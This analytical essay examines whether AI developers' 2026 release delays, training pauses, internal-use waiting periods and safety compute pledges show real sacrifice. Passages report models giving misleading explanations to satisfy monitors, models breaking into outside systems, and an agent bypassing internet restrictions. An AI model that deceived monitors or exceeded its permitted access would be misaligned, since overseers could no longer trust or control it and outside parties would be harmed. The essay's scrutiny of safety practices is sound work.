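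Scripps News reported that Amodei called the delays costly, but by early December they may not have cost Anthropic much yet. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, and cut the price by 20 per cent. Its previous frontier release, Opus 5.5, came in September. At that pace, the next model would have gone on sale in late December or January, and a pause on new releases would have lost few sales before then. Anthropic may have planned to release the next one sooner, though, since it already had at least one unreleased frontier model.

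Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have also told reporters about unreleased models. More than two dozen sources spoke to Axios for an article on 24 November, and some described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. This makes it more likely that the pause affects real products. It also makes the pause easier to explain commercially, because a company that had just sold shares to the public would have a lot to lose if it released a model it couldn't control. Anthropic's spokesperson rightly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a reason not to judge a developer's caution by its releases alone.

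Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other things may have caused the rise, and the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. But if investors did like the announcement, even a company that didn't care about safety could have made it to raise its share price. The pause will be better evidence of restraint if it continues after rivals begin to take Anthropic's customers.

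Google may do that soon. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Coding is Anthropic's most important market, so a pause now could quickly become expensive.

### Was the suspension of Fable 5 voluntary?

Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available Mythos-class model, was later suspended for about 18 days. Losing a flagship product for that long is expensive, and at first sight it looks like a larger sacrifice than many of the delays companies advertise.

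Anthropic probably did not suspend Fable 5 by choice, given the restrictions the White House had placed on its models. The lost sales would count as a voluntary cost only if Anthropic had suspended the model before the government acted, or kept it suspended for longer than the government required.

It can be hard to tell whether a company held back a model voluntarily, because companies and governments negotiate. A company may agree to a request because it expects an order if it refuses. Even under June's executive order on voluntary testing, agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models the scheme covers, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). thezvi takes a similar view of Anthropic's record as a whole in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term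 cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes compelled by pressure that is hard to see from outside.

Two other cases are hard to judge because the companies may have had ordinary business reasons for them. Google began offering Gemini 4 Argon to a restricted group, and Meta delayed one of its Muse models. A restricted release may protect the public, but it also lets a company find faults while it has few users and add chips gradually. Meta's delay was a sacrifice only if the model was otherwise ready to sell.

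### Models that went out anyway

The decisions to hold models back have to be weighed against releases where companies chose speed. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a planned launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, while earlier testers had been given months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that reports safety results, about three weeks later.

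A company that publishes its safety report after releasing a model may still have finished its tests and judged the model safe before release. But outsiders can't check that judgment until the report appears, and by then people are already using the model. Compressed testing is worse, because the company itself has less evidence when it decides whether the model is safe.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that before a model reached this level of danger, it would define the next level and its warning signs in detail, but it had not done so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the gap, and a spokesperson replied that the company had replaced the 2023 policy.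 Anthropic took on the stricter safeguards but did not delay the release to meet its earlier promise.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the system card, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. The omission matters more for DeepSeek than it would for OpenAI, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Anyone can download them and remove the guardrails, and the company can't take the model back if someone later discovers a danger. Transformer thought v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

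In the same month as the DeepSeek release, Google made Gemini 3 Deep Think available to subscribers after delays for safety evaluations, according to Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 147*. But less than a year later, it released the four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. That pace shows that Google didn't respond to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by releasing fewer models. It doesn't prove that Google rushed its tests, since it could have tested several models at once over a longer period.

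Anthropic also kept releasing models after that call. Ten days after the essay, it launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Anthropic paused general releases at the end of November, after it had put its newest models on the market.

### Which cases show a cost

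Judged by counterfactual cost, the cases come out as follows.

| Case | What happened | Does it show a counterfactual cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, 2025 | Postponed for safety evaluations | Possibly, but the length of the delay and Google's readiness to launch decide how much |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted to about 50 partners; general release of the model class in June | Yes, although a chip shortage may explain part of the delay |
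| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Suspended for about 18 days | Probably not a voluntary one, because the government had restricted Anthropic's models |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Released with its strongest cyber abilities limited | Probably a small one, since the rest of the model stayed on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Shelved shortly before its planned release | Probably, but the faults also made it a worse product |
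| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Restricted at the start | Can't be judged from the restriction alone |
| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Postponed | Can't be judged from the delay alone |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Cyber and biology uses blocked; some AI-research abilities limited in training | Yes for the biology filters; outsiders can't measure the training limit |
| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models postponed, with no end date | Too early to judge |

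## Pauses in training and limits on internal use

A company that withholds a finished model loses sales immediately. If it instead stops training, or keeps a new model from its own researchers, it can go on selling everything it already has, and the loss comes later, when its next model is delayed.

That can take a long time. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 after training it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*, and training can take many months. If a developer starts a training run in January instead of November, its customers may not notice the delay until the second half of the year. In the meantime, it can try to catch up by adding chips or shortening the tests at the end, though shorter tests would defeat the purpose by saving time at the expense of safety.

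A company gives up more by limiting internal use as its models become better at research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The estimate had a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is hostile to Anthropic. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core plan was to have its models build better models, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise.

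Outsiders see very little of a company's pauses in training or limits on internal use. Customers notice when they can't buy a model, but they don't see a training run start late. So a company can take credit for a pause it would have taken anyway, or pause without outsiders finding out.

### The August pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

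OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, two events led to it. The first was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The second came on 7 August, when GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework.

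OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it spent the time hardening its research environments, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It first wanted to learn from smaller runs how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

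OpenAI quickly resumed some of this smaller work, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted. Many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to upgraded systems, starting with safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2026) pointed out that outsiders could hardly judge whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident.

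It is hard to work out from this how much OpenAI gave up. A two-week pause doesn't necessarily delay a model by two weeks, because the company can use the chips for other jobs and return to the paused ones with better preparation. OpenAI held the largest run for at least the ten days between the announcement and 28 August, but outsiders don't know when it had planned to start the run.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. The slowdown can't have lasted long, since OpenAI began giving customers access to Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after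 the test results.

Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after finding that its models had reached real systems during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the pause in the training environments lasted several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

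These accounts don't have to conflict, because Anthropic stopped only part of its training and may not have thought of that as slowing down. It still released a major model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, about three weeks after it disclosed the pause. The pause may have delayed that model or made it weaker.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

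### OpenAI's September halt

OpenAI stopped much more of its work in September, after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause also covered any use of those models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI defined tools broadly, so the pause limited what its own employees could do with the models.

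Press accounts differ on what set off the halt and when. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents over the summer, when agents probed US government websites. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, supports the first explanation but dates the incident only to "September". OpenAI said the halt lasted 11 days and resumed training on 1 October, which implies a start on 20 September. The incident and the first stop therefore probably happened that day, although the wider pause may have begun a little later. The Associated Press may have linked the pause to the government websites because OpenAI disclosed both in the same week.

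To restart training, OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training, The Straits Times reported. That is a good sign, because a company that only wanted to be seen pausing would have had little reason to look so hard for flaws.

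There was less outside confirmation. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs. OpenAI announced that training had resumed on 23 October, more than three weeks after the fact.

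### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's largest announced delay was to a training run that hadn't started. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. ABC News reported that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale.

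Amodei said explicitly that the decision was not a response to a safety or security incident, or to any credible concern that one had occurred. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead.

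During the delay, Anthropic is doing several things that would be useful before a large training run:

- It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar ones.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing some outside software with its own.
- It is improving its reinforcement learning environments and the data it uses for pretraining.
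- It is checking whether major new training methods are safe, and whether people could still monitor the resulting models, before it adopts them.

Mathur reports these steps in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and adds that the company is moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods and start the large run in January with a better recipe, which would recover part of the six weeks.

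A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving on to reinforcement learning, which would have left a gap between large runs anyway. Most of the employees Anthropic had already moved to safety work came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. This is evidence against the suggestion, because a company that wanted to spend the gap on more reinforcement learning would be unlikely to move those people. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic hasn't said what it is using the chips for in the meantime.

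Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. But Anthropic probably disclosed the same delay, of more than a month, in its October prospectus, although it gave investors only the security reason and added alignment in November. The prospectus is better evidence than the November statement because a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported.

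### Fourteen days before internal use

In the same essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Employees may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei described the rule as an experiment, and the company may lengthen the wait. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has separately postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, but it hasn't published how long the delay lasted.

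In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a mathematician who thinks AI companies should stop altogether, calculated how little delay this would add. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer control it, and that no progress would take place during each 14-day wait. The six waits would then delay that point by 84 days, or less than three months.

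The second assumption overstates the rule's effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) accounted for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which estimates how fast progress might accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. In this model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of AI. It is still modest because the best AI already in use is only slightly worse than the new one. That reason holds even if the exact figures, which depend on a speculative forecast, are wrong.

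The rule may slow Anthropic down even less in practice. A developer has to test a new model before its employees can use it, and if those tests take ten days anyway, the rule adds only four. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended and whether a given project is capabilities research or safety research. The last distinction is often unclear, since making a model more reliable can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei didn't say whether anyone would check compliance with the 14-day rule or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

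### What six weeks might cost

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what the pretraining delay costs, but a simple formula gives some idea of the scale. Let *R* be Anthropic's annual revenue when the new model would have gone on sale, *s* the share of that revenue that the model would add, and *f* the fraction of the lost time that Anthropic recovers before the launch. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so

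lost revenue = *R* × *s* × 6/52 × (1 − *f*).

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $67 billion a year. Its revenue over the previous twelve months, which thezvi noted was $35 billion, is a poor guide to 2027 because the company had grown so quickly. If revenue kept growing at September's rate of 4 per cent a month, it would reach about $100 billion a year within ten months. The values of *s* and *f* in the table are guesses.

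| Estimate | Annual revenue | Share the new model adds | Lost time recovered | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $67 billion | 10% | Three-quarters | About $190 million |
| Middle | $67 billion | 25% | Half | About $970 million |
| High | $100 billion | 50% | None | About $5.8 billion |

The high estimate is 30 times the low one. The middle estimate of the loss doubles if the model adds half of revenue instead of a quarter, and it also doubles if Anthropic recovers none of the lost time. Using $100 billion for revenue raises it by about half. Outsiders know least about the first two numbers, which also create the most uncertainty. A cross-check is to assume instead that the delay pushes Anthropic's whole growth curve back by six weeks. At 4 per cent monthly growth, this would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year, which is within the same range.

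The formula leaves out customers who go to a rival and stay there. If customers worth 2 per cent of revenue left for a year, Anthropic would lose another $1.3 billion. The formula also leaves out factors that lower the true cost. Anthropic saves the expense of serving the customers it doesn't win, and it can use the idle chips for other work. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also slowed down that autumn because of its own halts, so the six weeks set Anthropic back less than they would have if OpenAI had been working at full speed.

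Anthropic can afford any of these amounts. The high estimate is about 7 per cent of the $81 billion it raised when it went public in November. The sharp rise in its shares on the day of the announcement is weak evidence that investors saw no cost. Tech Trenches noted that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

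### Precaution or repair?

A pause after an accident is weak evidence that a company puts safety ahead of profit. A company indifferent to safety would also stop to repair systems that had just let its models into other people's computers, because a second intrusion could bring lawsuits and new regulation. A pause before anything has gone wrong is more convincing, since a careless company has less reason to take one.

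Anthropic's August pause was a repair measure. The company had discovered intrusions from its own records, and it paused the kinds of work most likely to cause more. OpenAI's August pause was part repair and part precaution. The Hugging Face intrusion called for repairs, but nobody had reported any harm from Astra, and OpenAI slowed its work on that model because of what it might be able to do. In September, OpenAI had to stop the run that had gone wrong. Its choice to stop the others as well was a precaution, though after one very public failure it also had strong selfish reasons to stop them.

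Amodei describes the six-week delay as purely precautionary. This is plausible for the security work. The incidents of 2026 involved models getting out of their test environments, while the restricted clusters are meant to keep thieves out, and Anthropic has reported no theft of its weights. But in fixing 18,000 security issues, Anthropic was also repairing known weaknesses, even if nobody had exploited them.

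The claim is harder to accept for alignment. Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on the mistake with internet access, and NDTV reported that the company found no evidence of its models trying to evade human oversight. But in one case a model kept pursuing an impossible task until it gained access to a third party's system. Months of such reports from Anthropic and its rivals probably influenced the standard the company now wants its next model to meet. Amodei may be right that no single incident caused the delay, but the incidents may still have made it look necessary.

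Anthropic's six-week delay would be the best evidence of restraint among these pauses, because no reported accident forced it. But it is also the hardest to check, because it was a delay only if the company would really have started pretraining in November. Other organisations could confirm the incidents that preceded OpenAI's halts. Anthropic could have made its delay much easier to verify by showing a dated training plan to an outside evaluator before deciding to wait.

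## Computing power and staff given to safety work

A company can't recover the chip time it spends on safety, unlike some of the time it loses to a pause. So the share of its computing power that it gives to safety looks like a good measure of what it is willing to give up. Developers have promised or published several such shares since 2023, but the figures measure different things.

### One budget, three percentages

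Safety compute is the computing power used for safety work. A company might count only alignment research, or it might also include the tests it runs before a release and the systems that watch its models for misuse. To report safety compute as a share, it must also choose whether to divide by all the computing power it uses, the part it uses for research, or the amount it had on some past date. A company's total also depends on whether it includes rented computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the computing power of five large developers, separates what a developer uses from what it owns, because some mostly rent from cloud companies.

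Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing power in a year. Customers take 450, research takes 500, and 50 sit idle. Within research, 30 units go to alignment, 20 to testing models for dangerous abilities, and 50 to monitoring the company's own AI agents. Some time ago, when the company promised to support safety work, it had only 150 units a year. It could truthfully announce any of these figures:

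| What the company counts as safety | Share of all computing power | Share of research | Share of what it had when it made the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (30 units) | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| Alignment and testing (50 units) | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Alignment, testing and monitoring (100 units) | 10% | 20% | 67% |

The same alignment research comes to 3, 6 or 20 per cent, depending on which total it is divided by. A company can also reach 20 per cent by counting testing and monitoring as safety work and dividing by research alone.

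The share also depends on the period measured. If the alignment team did a third of its year's work in one month, it would use 24 per cent of that month's research computing. A company that published only that month's figure would make the team's share for the year look four times as large as it was.

A fixed share of the computing power a company had on a past date also becomes a smaller part of its total as the company grows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If computing power grew at that pace, a fifth of today's amount would be 5 per cent of the total in a year and just over 1 per cent in two years.

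### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power over the four years as the second, because it adds up to 80 per cent of what OpenAI's July 2023 chips could do in a year, rather than 20 per cent.

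Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the Superalignment team never got anything close to 20 per cent under any interpretation of the pledge. OpenAI's leadership set computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but it routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but it had to give up more ambitious ideas.

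These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. The New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Sam Altman also reported a lower share than OpenAI had promised. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* says the profile drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. In the profile, Altman explained safety researchers' departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety work.

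Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sources thought nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. A public promise should have made such an advocate unnecessary, since the team could have pointed to the amount it was promised. But there was no agreed way to calculate that amount, so the team's budget depended on Sutskever's relationships with the other executives.

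In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company and that it was still keeping the pledge. The original announcement partly supports the first claim, because it called the team OpenAI's main research bet and said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement set aside the computing power for aligning superintelligence, while the letter widened the purpose to "AI safety", which could also include filters on products already on sale.

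Strictly speaking, nobody can show that OpenAI broke its promise until the four years end in July 2027. By then the promise would be easy to keep. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, which is slower than Anthropic's recent growth, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 would be 2.5 per cent of its total three years later. The promise would have been hardest to keep in 2023 and 2024, when the promised amount was a larger share of OpenAI's computing power, and the team was short of computing power in those years.

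OpenAI may have refused the team computing power for ordinary business reasons rather than out of indifference to safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". In the months before February 2026, those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Teams working on video and image generation also felt neglected. But a reserved share of computing power should protect a team from competition with the rest of the company, and the pledge evidently didn't.

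Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected that account, telling The Irish Times that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power. He may well be right, but this doesn't show how much computing power went to safety, because most foundational research could be aimed at making models more capable.

### What the companies reported in 2026

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September that safety had taken about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called the figure conservative, because the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

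If purely safety work took 6 per cent of research computing and work that served both purposes took another 10, Anthropic would report 6 per cent, while a less strict company with the same split could count both and report 16.

Many accounts quote a second figure, 12 per cent, but disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that research driven by AI, whether or not it concerned safety, made up 12 per cent of Anthropic's research computing. Soni and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* say that safety took 12 per cent of the computing power used for research that AI carried out itself. The second reading is more likely, since two accounts give it independently of EconoTimes' wording and a third is compatible with it. On either reading, 12 per cent is not safety's share of all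 research computing.

The third account shows how quickly such a figure can change in the retelling. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The original figure was a share of research rather than of all computing resources, and it covered safety research rather than monitoring.

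Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent of research computing would be a smaller share of its total computing. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 per cent of its spending on computing. If research accounted for all the rest, the figure would be roughly 4 per cent of the total. That would exclude systems that screen customers' requests, if Anthropic counts them as part of serving customers.

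One week is also a small sample, and it came before the summer's incidents led Anthropic to pause some training and move staff, so the share could be higher now. Business Today notes that Anthropic also publicly called computing power an imperfect measure, because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. For example, a team that interviews experts about biological weapons might do valuable work with almost no computing power.

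OpenAI's Chen told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent toward safety. If he meant computing power, that is a change in safety's share, and outsiders would need to know the starting share to work out the current one. A company that went from 1 to 8 per cent would have moved more than one that had always given safety 15 per cent, but it would still be giving safety a smaller share.

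According to Constantin, OpenAI also said in August that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of that work, and that it wouldn't charge customers for it. This figure differs from the 20 per cent of 2023 because it applies only to the work that the system covers. If that work took a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add 2 per cent to the company's total. It is still a real cost, which OpenAI has to keep paying for as long as the monitoring runs.

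| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Aligning superintelligence; in OpenAI's later account, AI safety | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Four years, to July 2027 |
| Anthropic's estimate: 6% | Safety research, leaving out work that helps capability equally | Computing power used for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 |
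| OpenAI's monitoring: 20% | Watching the riskiest work | The cost of the work that the system watches | From August 2026 |

Nobody can rank the two companies from these figures. OpenAI's monitoring could cost more than all of Anthropic's safety research or much less, depending on how much work the monitoring covers. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a share and stating the total and dates it refers to, because a later drop could embarrass the company.

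### Moving people

Computing power helps safety work only if there are people who know what to run on it. When Anthropic postponed its next large training run in November 2026, it also said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, about 2 per cent of its staff and a larger share of its technical staff.

Staff transfers are harder to fake than a percentage, because the employees know whether they changed jobs. They can also be a bigger sacrifice than they appear. When an engineer leaves a training team, the team loses that person's knowledge of its systems and slows down until somebody else has learned it. The employees Anthropic had moved earlier came mostly from core technical teams, which makes it more likely that the transfers slowed its other work.

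But "safety projects" is about as loose a term as "safety compute". An engineer who protects a model's weights from thieves reduces the risk that criminals will use the model, but also protects the company's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit would pay for much of that work. Managers can also move people back within a few months without announcing it, so a transfer is stronger evidence if the company later reports how many stayed.

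OpenAI, by contrast, disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024 and told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would reassign them within the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI and only about 16 were left. That is one former employee's count, and he had left because he no longer trusted the company's leaders.

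OpenAI later also spread the work of its Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, across several other teams. This might improve safety, since a tester who sits with the people training a model can raise a problem early. But it makes the effort harder to measure, because a dedicated team has a definite headcount and budget, while a company that makes safety part of everyone's job can claim almost any number of safety staff.

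### How an outsider could check a share

Without access to a company's records, outsiders have had to rely on what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. Safety's share of Anthropic's output fell steadily, but the post acknowledges that Anthropic may have been doing just as much safety research as before while its product teams published more. Titles also don't show how many chips the work needed.

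Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a proper audit. They want it mainly to verify that developers are slowing down, which a company could do by moving computing power from capability research to customers. The same records would show how much goes to safety. The audit has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records how many hours of chip time the job used, on which type of chip and who started it, along with details such as the code and data for a research job or the model for a customer's request.
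2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity sat idle. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen jobs or projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
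4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capability work, since a company could otherwise keep improving its models under the name of safety. This rule is close to Anthropic's but stricter, because it applies even when the work helps capability much less than safety.

In a hypothetical audited disclosure, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for filters against misuse. Another 2 per cent serves customers and produces results that the company also trains on, and 7 per cent sits idle. Even with these figures, the safety share depends on what counts as safety work and what total it is divided by, but readers can calculate each version themselves. Non-capability research is 4 per cent of all computing power and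 about 6 per cent of the computing power used for research. Adding the filters raises the share of all computing power to 8 per cent.

The random sample would be a useful check. The company draws projects in proportion to the computing power they use, so a large project is more likely to come up. Suppose a company has passed off capability research as safety research, and the disguised work makes up a fraction *f* of the non-capability computing. A sample of 30 includes at least one disguised project with a probability of

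1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰.

If a tenth of the computing is disguised, the probability of catching it in one sample is 96 per cent. If a fiftieth is disguised, the probability falls to 45 per cent, though a company that publishes such samples every two weeks would probably be caught before long. This assumes that a reader could recognise the disguised work from the company's own description of it.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't work against a company determined to cheat. The company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or describe capability research as something else. It might not need to lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target can classify doubtful cases in whatever way helps them meet it. Dean and Larsen estimate that with additional measures, an auditor could keep the error to about 6 per cent even against such a company.

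That accuracy would be enough for their purpose, because in their example pacing cuts capability research from 66 per cent of computing power to 20, a change an auditor could hardly miss. It would be much less useful for checking safety research. If the error is 6 per cent of all computing power, an auditor couldn't tell a company that gives 4 per cent to safety research from one that gives 8.

They also want companies to face consequences for false figures. A company would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move it to its financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. They expect the risk of personal liability to make executives check their own numbers. Anthropic has taken a smaller step, saying in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside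 evaluators working inside the company will monitor figures such as its compute shares.

### Where the chips would come from

A company that wants to give more computing power to safety has to take it from something else. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that restricting a dangerous model doesn't automatically shift computing power to safety work. In the week after OpenAI moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments, chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Allocation to its other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

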